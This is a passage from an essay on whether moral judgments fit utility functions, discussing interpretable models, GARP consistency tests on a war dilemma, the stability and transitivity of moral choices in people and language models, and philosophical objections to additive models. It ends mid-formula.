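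A tree has no exchange rate, so it is less useful to someone who wants to know how many extra years of life would make up for having no dependents. The effects of changing it are also more local. Raising the weight on alcohol affects every choice between patients who drink different amounts, whereas changing one branch affects only the cases that reach it. For a person who thinks the model mistreats one kind of patient, that makes a tree easier to correct. (Its lower accuracy may partly reflect how the researchers fitted it. Rudin argues that older methods build trees one question at a time and miss better ones that modern computers can find.)

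A user can still test a neural network's results. Awad and colleagues point out that researchers already study hiring this way, by sending out applications that are identical except for the applicant's gender. A patient could ask what the network would have decided if he had been ten years younger. But he could test only the changes he thought of, and he would have no number to object to. One network trained on Moral Machine data for *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* had more than 3,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 22 in the additive model.

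The gain in accuracy from such a network was small. In the 2019 study by Agrawal and colleagues, the network predicted 77.4% of choices and the additive model 76.3%, or 77.1% after they added six new terms. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) likewise describes additive models as still competitive with neural networks on tables of well-defined features, particularly when data are scarce. But a car on the road starts from camera images, not a table. Another system, very probably a neural network, has to find the people in those images, and readable moral weights would not help anyone check whether it had mistaken a child for a short adult.

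Readable models also make ordinary errors easier to find. COMPAS uses more than 130 items of information, and Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all assessments will contain an error. She also found that a three-rule model based only on age and past crimes was equally accurate. A defendant could check those entries himself, and a judge could see at once that the model ignored the seriousness of the current charge.

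### From seeing a weight to justifying it

If a car gives extra weight to doctors, a readable model lets an observer see that it does. The weight is not an argument for or against this preference, but people who can see it know what they are disagreeing about. Some may object because they think every life has equal worth, while others may defend it because a doctor will save others.

A weight that accurately reflects what most people think may still be the wrong one to act on. In 2016 the German government set up a commission to decide which ethical principles should govern self-driving cars, and the commission prohibited the cars from choosing between victims by age. Awad and colleagues contrast this with surveys in which the public was typically willing to spare the young over the old. If the commission was right, a car should not give extra weight to children, even though an accurate model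 of public opinion would.

They describe a way to bring the two closer together for kidney allocation. Researchers first ask the public which features of patients are morally relevant, such as urgency, and which are not, such as race. They then estimate weights on the relevant features from people's choices between pairs of patients, and adjust those weights using evidence about what unbiased people would choose. This could remove some prejudices that a simple survey would reproduce. But someone has to decide what counts as bias, and people who disagree about whether to favour the young will probably disagree about that too.

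Some objectionable effects aren't visible in the weights. Awad and colleagues imagine an algorithm that gives priority to patients in better general health, which sounds reasonable. Poorer patients are more likely to have other illnesses, so the algorithm may systematically disadvantage them, even though it has no weight on income. To discover this, researchers would have to run it on real patient data and compare the results for richer and poorer patients.

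Changing a weight may also fail to remove an objectionable preference. Suppose the hospital whose staff favoured doctors decides that staff should not favour colleagues. Setting the weight on "colleague" to zero could remove the whole advantage of 0.6, half of it or none, depending on how the model happened to split it between "doctor" and "colleague". Deleting the "colleague" feature and refitting the model would be worse, because the weight on "doctor" would then include the entire 0.6. The hospital's own doctors would keep their advantage, and "colleague" would no longer appear in the list of weights.

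## Are moral choices consistent enough to fit a utility function?

Estimated weights describe a person only if her choices are consistent. If one answer implies that she thinks outcome A is better than outcome B, and another implies the reverse, no utility function can account for both unless one was a mistake. Researchers have looked for such contradictions within a single session and by asking the same people the same questions days later.

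### A war with more than two endings

Most dilemmas in moral psychology offer two options, such as pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley or letting it kill five others. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, wrote a dilemma that also has options in between. Two foreign countries are at war, and country A is certain to win. It can keep fighting with conventional weapons, which will kill soldiers on both sides, or bomb country B's cities, which will kill civilians but make B surrender sooner. It can also do some of each.

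In one version, 6 million soldiers will die if A drops no bombs. Killing 4 million civilians would save all of the soldiers, and killing fewer would save about three soldiers for every two civilians killed. Respondents picked the outcome that felt morally right to them from a list of five, with deaths rounded to the nearest million.

Across the 21 versions, the number of soldiers at risk ranged from 2 to 7 million, and the number saved for each civilian killed ranged from 1.17 to 7, so maximum bombing always led to the fewest deaths overall. Six versions offered only the two extremes, and the other 15 also offered one to five options in between.

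Each of the 1,745 respondents, all American adults, answered all 21 versions under two framings, making 42 judgments in a session of about 15 minutes. In the baseline framing, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

In at least one framing, 71% of respondents chose an intermediate option at least once. Few of these compromises look accidental, because 85% of the people who compromised within a framing did so at least three times. When an intermediate option was available, compromisers chose it 58% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the view that people treat a ban on killing bystanders as non-negotiable.

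### When do two choices contradict each other?

Nobody saw the same version twice under the same framing, so Guzmán and colleagues had to look for contradictions between different versions. They used the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), which economists developed to test whether a shopper's purchases are consistent as prices and income change. A shopper's budget line shows the combinations of two goods that she can afford. In the war dilemma, the goods are civilians' lives and soldiers' lives, and the line shows the combinations of surviving civilians and soldiers that country A can bring about.

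Two of the actual versions illustrate the test. In one, killing 4 million civilians would save all 5 million soldiers at risk. In the other, killing 3 million civilians would save all 7 million soldiers at risk. The lines cross at about 1.8 million civilians spared and 2.7 million soldiers saved. Each pair of numbers below gives civilians spared, then soldiers saved, in millions.

| Version | Options |
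|---|---|
| 5 million soldiers, 4 million civilians | (4, 0), (3, 1), (2, 2), (1, 3), (0, 5) |
| 7 million soldiers, 3 million civilians | (3, 0), (2, 2), (1, 4), (0, 7) |

Suppose a respondent chooses (1, 3) in the 5-million version. She could have chosen (3, 1), so she must consider (1, 3) at least as right. (3, 1) is better than (3, 0), since it saves a million more soldiers and just as many civilians. Her choice therefore implies that (1, 3) is better than (3, 0).

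Now suppose that in the 7-million version she chooses (3, 0). She could have had (1, 4), which is better than (1, 3), so this choice implies that (3, 0) is better than (1, 3), which contradicts her choice in the other version. On a graph, each of her choices lies below the line she faced in the other version, so each time she could have had something better than what she chose the other time.

She would have been consistent if she had chosen (1, 4) or (0, 7) in the 7-million version, because neither was available in the 5-million version. If she had started with (3, 1), no later choice from the 7-million version could have contradicted it, because (3, 1) was not available there.

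Choices on two lines reveal only some contradictions, but choices on 21 lines reveal many more, because GARP also applies to chains of choices. If a respondent's choices imply that A is at least as right as B, and B at least as right as C, GARP rules out any choice implying that C is strictly better than A. The researchers counted the pairs of outcomes about which each respondent's choices contradicted each other. The highest possible count was 152.

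The test depends on the assumption that saving more people is better when nobody else dies as a result. Without it, as Guzmán and colleagues point out, an observer could explain any set of answers by claiming that the respondent was indifferent between all the outcomes. A utility function that gives every outcome the same number fits everything. With the assumption, GARP has real content, and it works in both directions. Anyone who maximises a utility function of the usual shape will satisfy it. Conversely, if someone's choices satisfy it, there is some utility function, always favouring more lives, that reproduces them all. (The economist Sydney Afriat proved the classic version of this result in 1967.)

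### How consistent were the answers?

The share of respondents who never violated GARP was 71% in the baseline framing and 77% and 78% in the other two. The table compares the baseline results with those of simulated respondents.

| Respondents | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| People who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| People who switched between the extremes | 53% | 88% | 0 |
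| Simulated: random answers | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Simulated: random answers that follow the group's average in each version | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: consistent apart from one random slip | 39% | 76% | 1 |

The figure for all respondents is inflated, because a person who always spares every civilian cannot violate GARP, and 367 respondents gave the same extreme answer all 42 times. GARP is a harder test for people who compromised, but 59% of them had no violations in the baseline framing, and 58% and 64% had none in the other two. They were more consistent than simulated respondents who made just one mistake. This is strong evidence that, within a block of 21 questions, most people's answers fit some utility function almost perfectly.

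The evidence does not show that a single function fits both framings. Between framings, 78% of respondents changed at least some of their answers, but these changes could not count as GARP violations because the researchers applied GARP to each framing separately. The changes mostly made moral sense. Among all respondents, 69% never spared more civilians when the civilians had supported the war than when they had opposed it, and never saved more volunteers than conscripts. Fewer than 1% of simulated respondents met both conditions. About half of the people who changed their answers had no GARP violations in either framing. They behaved like the parent on the school trip, whose weights differ between settings but stay the same within each one.

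### Why compromise needs a curve

The models of self-driving cars multiply the number of survivors of each kind by a weight and add up the results. Applied to the war, with a weight of 0.61 on civilians and 0.39 on soldiers, the same method gives

U = 0.61c + 0.39s

with c standing for the civilians who survive and s for the soldiers who do, both in millions. This is a linear function, because each additional million civilians adds the same 0.61 however many are already safe.

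A linear function cannot produce compromises here. In the version with 6 million soldiers and 4 million civilians, killing a million civilians lowers utility by 0.61 and saves 1.5 million soldiers, which raises it by 1.5 × 0.39 = 0.585. Each million civilians killed has the same net effect, so the best option is to spare them all. If each civilian killed saved more than 0.61/0.39 (about 1.56) soldiers, the best option would be to kill them all. The options in the middle are as good as the extremes only at exactly that ratio.

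The people who compromised rarely violated GARP, so their choices don't look like the result of random error. Error could scatter a linear respondent's choices across the middle when the rate is near 1.56, but those choices would often violate GARP.

Guzmán and colleagues instead fitted a curved function to the average answers:

U = α^(1/σ) × c^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × s^((σ−1)/σ)

Here α is the weight on civilians, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which says how strongly the choice responds to the rate at which civilians' deaths save soldiers. In the baseline framing, α was 0.61 and σ was almost exactly 2. With σ = 2, the formula simplifies to

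U = √(0.61c) + √(0.39s)

The square root rises more and more slowly, so sparing the first million civilians adds more than sparing the fourth. The table shows both functions at five points on the 6-million line.

| Civilians spared (millions) | Soldiers saved (millions) | Linear utility | Curved utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2.440 | 1.562 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.415 | 2.118 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.390 | 2.186 |
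| 1 | 4.5 | 2.365 | 2.106 |
| 0 | 6 | 2.340 | 1.530 |

The linear utility falls steadily from top to bottom, whereas the curved utility peaks in the middle. To find the exact peak, we look for the point where losing one more civilian costs as much utility as the 1.5 soldiers saved would add. That happens when

s/c = 1.5² × 0.39/0.61 = 1.44

Together with the line s = 6 − 1.5c, this gives about 2.0 million civilians spared and 2.9 million soldiers saved.

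The exponent of 2 in that equation is σ, so if each civilian killed saved twice as many soldiers, the best ratio of soldiers saved to civilians spared would be four times as high. Under the curved function, the best choice saves 43% of the soldiers when each civilian's death saves 1.2 of them, 49% at 1.5, 66% at 3 and 79% at 6. Under the linear function, the best choice switches from saving no soldiers to saving all of them at 1.56.

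With a curve, the two weights no longer fix a single exchange rate. When 3 million civilians and 1.5 million soldiers survive, one more civilian is worth 0.88 soldiers. When only 1 million civilians and 4.5 million soldiers survive, one more civilian is worth 2.65. An observer who read off 0.61/0.39 and concluded that a civilian always counts for 1.56 soldiers would be wrong almost everywhere on the line. (The curved function is still additive, because it adds a term for civilians to a separate term for soldiers.)

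The estimated weight also changed with the framing. It fell to 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war, which makes the two groups count about equally, and rose to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. The elasticity stayed close to 2 throughout. The effect of context was therefore surprisingly orderly, which favours the model, since changing one fact about the story mainly changed the weight.

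### Can people rank moral wrongs?

In the war dilemma, respondents choose amounts of two goods. A more basic requirement for a utility function is that a person's ranking of different kinds of wrong, such as cruelty, cheating and disloyalty, is transitive.

Consistency is hard to test because people do not always give the same answer to the same question. Suppose someone finds three wrongs equally bad and picks at random each time she compares two of them. Her three answers can turn out eight ways, two of which form a cycle, so she will look intransitive a quarter of the time. In a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) objected that the study measured intransitivity with an index that was not based on any model of how choices vary. They reclassified its participants using models that allow for variation.

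Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, applied such models to the moral judgments of 28 people, who compared violations of different moral principles. They tested three descriptions of each person:

- One noisy ranking: she has a fixed order and follows it at least half the time in every comparison.
- One ranking with little noise: she has a fixed order and rarely departs from it.
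- Several rankings: her order varies from one occasion to another, but is transitive on each occasion.

The logistic formula is a special case of both the one-noisy-ranking description and the several-rankings description, but some patterns of choice fit only the second. For example, a woman might be equally likely to be in any of three moods. In one she ranks cruelty above cheating above disloyalty, in another cheating above disloyalty above cruelty, and in the third disloyalty above cruelty above cheating. Her ranking is consistent within each mood, yet over many occasions she picks cruelty over cheating, cheating over disloyalty, and disloyalty over cruelty, each two thirds of the time. No single utility function can give the higher number to the option she usually picks in all three comparisons.

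All 28 people's answers were compatible with both a single noisy ranking and several rankings. The description that allowed only a little noise fit the answers poorly. A statistical comparison by Regenwetter and colleagues favoured several rankings.

A sample of 28 people is too small to show much about how common intransitive moral views are in the wider population. The results give the utility model some support, since nobody's choices clearly ruled out an underlying order. But they also count against any version in which people apply a fixed list of weights almost without error. If the several-rankings description is right, each person's weights vary, and a single estimate for that person is an average of them.

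*Temporal variability in moral value judgement* (Surdina and Sanborn, 2017), a small study, also suggests that values fluctuate. Students completed a questionnaire about moral values six times within about 25 minutes, marking each answer on a slider. Their answers about harm and fairness tended to move together, separately from their answers about loyalty, authority and purity. If careless use of the slider were the only source of variation, answers about every topic should have varied in the same way. However, the statistical advantage of treating the answers as two groups was modest, and the students were rating statements rather than choosing between options.

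### Asking the same question again

Consistency within one session could reflect a passing mood. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, therefore questioned people in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants chose 60 times which of two patients should receive a kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise.

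Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger study with the same design. For each repeated pair of patients, both teams identified the patient a participant chose more often and counted how often she chose the other.

| | Boerstler and colleagues, first study | Boerstler and colleagues, second study | Keswani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 19 | 52 | 404 |
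| Sessions | Up to 10 | Up to 10 | 3 to 5 |
| Features of each patient | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Departures from the usual choice | About 10% in the one pair that clearly divided participants | 12–14% in pairs that divided participants, at most 1% in the others | 6–20% on average, depending on the pair |

These percentages overstate how consistent people are. Someone who tossed a coin for all 20 presentations of a pair would still choose one patient more often, and so would depart from that "usual" choice only about 41% of the time. A rate of 14% is about a third of that chance rate. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

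Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason for inconsistent choices. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they changed fewer than 2% of them. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. In one pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the others.

The departures were most common in close decisions. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each participant's weights and used them to score the two patients in each pair. In the pairs that divided participants, people whose scores for the two patients were further apart made more stable choices (a correlation of 0.54), as the logistic formula predicts. The researchers had rescaled everyone's weights to the same overall size, so erratic answers alone could not make all of a person's decisions look close.

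They also compared whole sets of choices by fitting a separate model to each session and using it to predict how the participant would choose in every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 80% of the pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73%. Some of the disagreement between sessions arose because 60 choices are too few to fit a model precisely. When the researchers simulated people who followed a fixed rule without error, models from different sessions still agreed on only 89% of the pairs. The gap between 89% and 80% is therefore a better measure of how much real people varied than the gap between 100% and 80%.

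### Noise, learning or a new view?

A participant may change her answer for several reasons. Suppose that in early sessions she chooses the patient who drinks less, and in later sessions the heavier drinker. She may be getting tired and no longer reading the line about drinking. She may have learned from dozens of cases that drinking matters less to her than she thought. Or she may have read an article between sessions and decided that alcoholism is an illness and that nobody should be denied a kidney because of it. In all three cases, her estimated weight on alcohol shrinks.

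Anyone who wants to act on her values should treat these cases differently. Her later answers deserve more attention if she has learned something or changed her mind, and less if she is tired. She may also simply be indifferent between the two patients, as Boerstler and colleagues point out. Then her answers can change from day to day while her view stays exactly the same. (The patients, of course, are not indifferent.)

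To look for patterns, Keswani and colleagues grouped their 404 participants by whether their answers to repeated pairs were stable and whether the models fitted to their sessions were stable.

- The 147 people who were stable in both ways relied on fewer features as time went on, and so did the 49 whose answers were stable but whose models were not.
- The 55 people with unstable answers but stable models used many features throughout, and changed their weights little.
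- The 153 people who were unstable in both ways also used many features, but the importance they gave to each one shifted a good deal between sessions.

The researchers split the sample at the median on each measure, so about half the people would count as unstable on each, however small the changes were. Even so, a model trained on each person's own answers made errors 16 percentage points more often for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. Predictions for people unstable on both also tended to get worse the more time had passed since the session used for training.

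People may rely on fewer features because they are tired, or because they are working out what they care about as they answer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot settle which, because they don't show why someone changed. That seems right about any single changed answer. The order of the answers can help a little, since someone who switches once and keeps her new answer seems more likely to have changed her mind than someone who goes back and forth. But fatigue that sets in halfway through the study would also produce a single switch. Asking her for her reasons, or testing her again after a long rest, would be more informative.

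Both studies gave members of the public imaginary cases over a period of days. Doctors who make such decisions in practice may be more consistent, and people may change more over years than over two weeks. Judgments about sacrificial dilemmas, in which some people must die for others to live, are similarly unstable over time. Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier work in which 8–20% of participants reversed their judgment when they faced the same dilemma again.

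Changing the form of a question can alter moral judgments more than the passage of time does. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports that moral judgments can reverse completely from one task to another. The researchers take this as support for the view that people sometimes construct a moral judgment on the spot to suit the task. The respondents in the war dilemma answered the same kind of question 42 times, so their consistency does not show that the same weights would predict their answers in another format.

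### Language models and the trouble with averages

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, applied the same kind of transitivity test to five language models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers described two wrongs in each prompt and asked which was worse. Seven moral principles gave 21 pairs, and the researchers posed each pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, for 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They could read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output, so they did not need to ask any question more than once.

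The test is demanding because only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 ways to settle 21 comparisons (0.24%) form a ranking. Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted one noisy ranking. Only 8 fitted a ranking decisively, meaning the model's output favoured the higher-ranked wrong with a probability of at least 90% in every comparison. Thirteen fitted a mixture of several rankings. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting one ranking, 6 of them decisively.

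In 26 of 30 cases, swapping the order of the two wrongs changed either the ranking or the way the choices failed to form one. These results cover only answers given with reasoning switched off, from five models that newer ones have since replaced as the strongest available.

Averaging each model's 12 sets seemed to remove the disorder. Four of the five models then had a clean ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. But these averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets.

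A small example shows how averaging can create order. Call three wrongs A, B and C, and suppose we have two sets of choices.

| Comparison | One set | Another set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judged worse than B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B judged worse than C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| A judged worse than C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

Suppose that in one set of choices, A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, and that a second set has the opposite cycle. Neither set contains a consistent ranking, but their average can rank A above B above C. Averaging can also produce a cycle from two sets that each have a consistent ranking.

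Averages of people's answers carry the same risk. The curved function for the war dilemma fits the average answers extremely well, but a population in which nobody compromised could have produced the same averages. Suppose everyone had a linear function and switched from sparing all the civilians to saving all the soldiers at some personal threshold. If 43% of people had thresholds below 1.2 soldiers per civilian, 49% below 1.5 and 66% below 3, the average share of soldiers saved would follow the curve exactly. Guzmán and colleagues had to examine each person's answers separately to show that many respondents did compromise. The values 0.61 and 2 still describe an average respondent, and individuals may have quite different curves.

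### Consistency without weighing

For each person with no GARP violations, some utility function reproduces every choice they made in that framing of the task, so they chose as if they were maximizing it. Guzmán and colleagues note that most economists are content with this as-if reading, but argue that the mind does construct such a function. On their account, an unconscious system assigns weights to the lives at stake, builds a temporary function that measures how right each outcome is, and picks the best outcome available.

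Their main argument is that nothing else, including inflexible rules and conscious reasoning, could produce consistent compromises. The 21 versions contain 29 different outcomes, so a respondent who checked each new answer against her earlier ones to avoid contradictions might have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons.

But a simple rule can also produce consistent choices. Suppose a respondent always sacrifices half the civilians, rounding up to the next million when half is not on the list. She would kill 2 million out of 4, 2 million out of 3, and 1 million out of 1. She never considers how many soldiers this saves or what a civilian's life is worth compared with a soldier's. She would still have no GARP violations in any of the 21 versions, because her choices always maximise the number of civilians spared multiplied by the number of soldiers saved. To an observer, she would seem to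 be weighing the lives consistently, with a curved utility function.

She would not need to remember her earlier answers either. As Guzmán and colleagues themselves observe, someone who maximises a fixed function avoids contradictions without trying. The same is true of anyone who sticks to a suitable rule, consciously or not. Only a person who makes up each answer afresh and then checks it for consistency would have to make the 435 comparisons.

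Some respondents must have taken into account how many soldiers each civilian's death saved, either by weighing or by a more complicated rule. The average share of soldiers saved rose steadily as that number increased, but if everyone had been halving, the share would have stayed at roughly a half in the versions with middle options. Counting GARP violations cannot identify these respondents, because a person who halves and a person who weighs can both have zero violations.

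## Can the contributions of separate principles be added up?

If a person's choices are consistent, some utility function fits them, but it could take many shapes. Nearly all the models so far, even the curved function for the war dilemma, have been additive, meaning that each principle makes its own contribution and the utility is the sum of those contributions.

An additive model assumes that a principle makes the same difference whatever else is true. If keeping a promise adds 50 units to an option's utility, it adds 50 whether breaking the promise would cost someone a pound or lead to their death.

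### When is a sum possible?

The first requirement is independence, which means that whatever two outcomes have in common must not affect which is better. Suppose the woman with the sister ranks outcomes by how much her sister and some strangers gain. If she prefers a gain of 10 for her sister to a gain of 5 when the strangers get nothing in both outcomes, she must also prefer the larger gain when the strangers get 20 in both. Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, expresses the same idea in terms of reasons: one reason must not affect the weight of another.

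The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that independence is enough when at least three principles matter, provided that it holds for groups of principles as well as single ones and that amounts can vary continuously. With only two principles, the ranking must meet a further condition. Suppose the woman accepts both of these trades:

- Raising her sister's gain from 0 to 5 makes up for cutting the strangers' gain from 10 to 0.
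- Raising her sister's gain from 5 to 10 makes up for cutting the strangers' gain from 20 to 10.

If her utility is a sum, she must also accept the two trades combined, so raising her sister's gain from 0 to 10 must make up for cutting the strangers' gain from 20 to 0. In 1964 Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that this condition, together with independence and some technical assumptions, guarantees that a ranking can be represented by a sum. The main technical assumption is that the amount of one good can always vary finely enough to balance a change in the other. Yes-or-no features, such as being a doctor, can't, so a ranking based on them may have to pass further tests of the same kind.

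An additive utility for gambles requires a stricter condition, which Keeney and Raiffa call additive independence. Suppose a coin toss decides who gets help. In one gamble, either the sister and the strangers all get help or nobody does. In the other, either the sister gets help or the strangers do. Each party has an even chance of help in both gambles, so an additive utility gives the two gambles the same expected value. A woman who dreads leaving everyone without help will prefer the second. Her utility for gambles is then not additive, even if a sum reproduces her ranking of outcomes that are certain.

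### Consent and harm

Some rankings fail the first requirement. Suppose a researcher can either count the people who walk past a shop or give them painful electric shocks, with or without their agreement. An observer rates the four possibilities:

| | They agreed | They did not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Counting them | 10 | 10 |
| Shocking them | 6 | 0 |

Consent makes a large difference to the scores for the shocks but none to those for the counting. In an additive model, each score is one number for the act plus another for whether there was consent. The two scores in the first row are equal, so consent and its absence must contribute the same amount. The two scores in the second row should then be equal too, but they are not.

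Rescaling the scores cannot remove the contradiction, because any rescaling that preserves the ranking also preserves which scores are equal. The first row would still be a tie and the second would not.

The proof depends on the tie being exact. If the observer thought it slightly better to ask people before counting them, her scores might be 10, 9, 6 and 0. We could replace these with 3, 2, 1 and 0, which keep the order and are additive, with harmlessness adding 2 and consent adding 1. So we could not tell from her ranking alone that consent matters more to her when an act is harmful, but we could tell from how often she makes each choice. With the original scores and b = 1, the logistic formula implies that she prefers the version with consent 73% of the time for counting and 99.8% of the time for shocks. The additive scores imply the same percentage for both.

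Multiplication is easier to handle. Suppose a donor scores a gift by multiplying the number of people it helps by the amount each gains.

| | Each gains 5 | Each gains 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 5 | 10 |
| Four people | 20 | 40 |

Doubling the gain adds 5 to the score in the first row and 20 in the second, so the scores are not additive. Taking logarithms makes them additive, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. The logarithms are 1.61 and 2.30 in the first row and 3.00 and 3.69 in the second, so doubling the gain adds 0.69 in both rows. The order of the four gifts stays the same.

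The consent table also contains a product. A shock is worse than counting by 4 units with consent and by 10 units without it, so we can multiply the amount of harm by 4 or by 10. If counting people did them a hundredth as much harm as a shock, the two products for counting would be 0.04 and 0.10. Lack of consent would then make either act 2.5 times as bad, and taking logarithms would make the pattern additive. But if counting does no harm, both products are zero, so we can't take their logarithms.

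Taking logarithms preserves a ranking but changes the predictions of a random utility model. With the original scores, the donor almost always chooses to give four people 10 units each rather than 5. With the logarithms and the same b, she does so only 67% of the time. A modeller who takes logarithms therefore proposes a different theory of how people choose, and data on choice frequencies can test it.

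### Kagan's objection

Philosophers often test whether a feature matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that feature. James Rachels did this in 1975 with killing and letting die. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones sets out to drown his own cousin, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and lets him drown. Rachels thought Smith behaved no worse than Jones, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. In a utility model, the difference between killing and letting die would then have a weight of zero.

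The philosopher Shelly Kagan criticised such arguments in *The additive fallacy* (1988). Following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, we can set out the reasoning he attacks in four steps:

1. The two cases are alike except that Smith kills and Jones lets die.
2. Smith's behaviour is no worse than Jones's.
3. If a feature matters morally, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that feature.
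4. Therefore, the difference between killing and letting die does not matter morally.

Kagan rejects the third step, which assumes that an act's moral status is the sum of the separate effects of its features. He thinks we have no good reason to believe that features combine by addition rather than by multiplication or some other function.

He also points out that other pairs of cases may give the opposite answer. Suppose one doctor uses the last of a drug to save five patients, knowing that a sixth will die without it. Another kills a patient to make a drug from his body that will save five others. Both want to save the five, and one person dies either way, but most people would think the second doctor's act far worse. If this pair is as well matched as Rachels's, we can use the third step to prove both that killing is worse than letting die and that it isn't.

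Other philosophers doubt that Rachels's cases support even the first two steps. Scott Hill objects that Jones could either kill his cousin or let him die, while Smith never had the option of merely letting him die. Frances Kamm thinks that if killing the man responsible would bring the child back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Warren Quinn accepts that the two may be equally bad, but argues that killing is harder to justify. He compares this to your right to keep people out of your home. The police can override that right more easily than ordinary citizens can, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse.

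Quinn's distinction matters to anyone who estimates weights. Respondents might rate Smith and Jones as equally bad, yet require many more lives to be at stake before they would accept killing someone than before they would accept letting someone die.

Kagan's argument means that an experimenter who measures the weight on killing in one pair of cases can't assume it will be the same in another, though it doesn't show that moral judgments are never additive. This weakens the case for using abstract principles, whose main attraction was that their weights would carry over to new cases.

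### Considerations that change sides

In the consent example, a consideration matters in one setting and not in another. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that a consideration can even turn from a reason for an act into a reason against it. *Particular Reasons* (Berker, 2007) gives examples. Someone's pleasure usually counts in favour of what he is doing, but if he is torturing a cat for fun, his pleasure arguably makes the act worse. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it, but perhaps it is no reason if you had stolen the book.

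Dancy calls this view holism about reasons. He also claims, separately, that the reasons in a situation need not combine by addition. The first claim does not imply the second, since the weight of each reason might depend on the context while the overall verdict was still the sum of those weights. Someone who sees only the choices often cannot tell whether the weights change with context or the reasons combine in some way other than addition.

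A reversal rules out an additive ranking even more plainly than the consent example does. In *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Brown (2020) discusses a view he attributes to Kant, that it is better if a virtuous person is happy than unhappy, but better if a vicious person is unhappy. A sum would give happiness the same contribution in both cases, but this view requires it to contribute more than unhappiness in the first and less in the second. There was a real reversal of this kind among the readers who thought better of a neighbour for choosing his cousin over a stranger, but worse of a professor for doing the same.

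These examples count against additive utility functions but not utility functions in general, because a function can make the effect of happiness depend on virtue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains that holism is compatible with rules that state when a consideration counts. On one reading, Kant thought that a person's happiness counts in favour of an act if and only if the act is consistent with the moral law.

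Dancy and other particularists go further and deny that any finite formula could describe how reasons arise and combine. If they are right, a modeller can at best approximate moral judgment. But Berker argues that this position undermines the idea of a reason. He compares it to a version of Newton's physics in which the force between two bodies could change with the position of every other body, and no formula described how the forces combined. It would be hard to understand what "force" meant in such a theory. Similarly, if pleasure can count for or against an act with no general pattern, and nothing general connects such reasons to what is right, it is unclear what it means to say that pleasure "counts in favour" of an act.

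### Three ways to save the sum

A defender of additive models can describe the principles more finely. The feature that counts against an act may be harm without consent, which is absent from all the harmless cases, and the feature that counts in its favour may be innocent pleasure, which the cat's torturer does not feel. Keeling considers a bomb that will explode if exactly one of two villains gets past the guards. We ought to panic if one villain succeeds, but not if both do or neither does. No weights on the two villains' success can produce this pattern, because if each success is enough for panic on its own, the two together must be more than enough. The obvious reply is that the basic reason to panic is that the bomb will explode, not that a villain has succeeded. *Is value additive?*, by Schwarz, similarly defends addition for whatever has value in its own right.

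(Keeling's main objection concerns a version of the theory in which an act is right when its reasons add up to more than zero, and the absence of a reason counts against the act as much as its presence counts in favour. Such a theory can't handle both acts that need either of two reasons and acts that need both. A utility model can, because the alternative to acting has its own utility, which can set the bar at any height.)

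The trouble with finer descriptions is that they can make anything additive. Brown shows this by choosing unusual parts for each case. Suppose the four cases in Kant's view have these values: 9 for virtuous and happy, 3 for virtuous and unhappy, 0 for vicious and happy, and 3 for vicious and unhappy. We can reproduce all four by giving values to these statements and adding up the ones that are true of a person:

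| Statement | Value |
|---|---|
| She is virtuous or unhappy | 5 |
| She is virtuous or happy | 2 |
| She is vicious or happy | 2 |
| She is vicious or unhappy | −4 |

The first three statements are true of someone virtuous and happy, which gives 5 + 2 + 2 = 9. The last three are true of someone vicious and happy, which gives 2 + 2 − 4 = 0. The other two cases work the same way. But with four numbers for four cases, we could have matched any other values, so the sum predicts nothing. Descriptions such as "innocent pleasure" are more natural than these statements, but each refinement still makes a principle apply to fewer cases. If every reason includes all the relevant circumstances, the same reason will seldom occur twice, and a learner will have little to generalise from.

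Another reply is to keep the original principles and add interaction terms, which apply only when two or more features occur together. Let h be 1 for a shock and 0 for counting, and let n be 1 if the people did not agree and 0 if they did. The formula

U = 10 − 4h − 6hn

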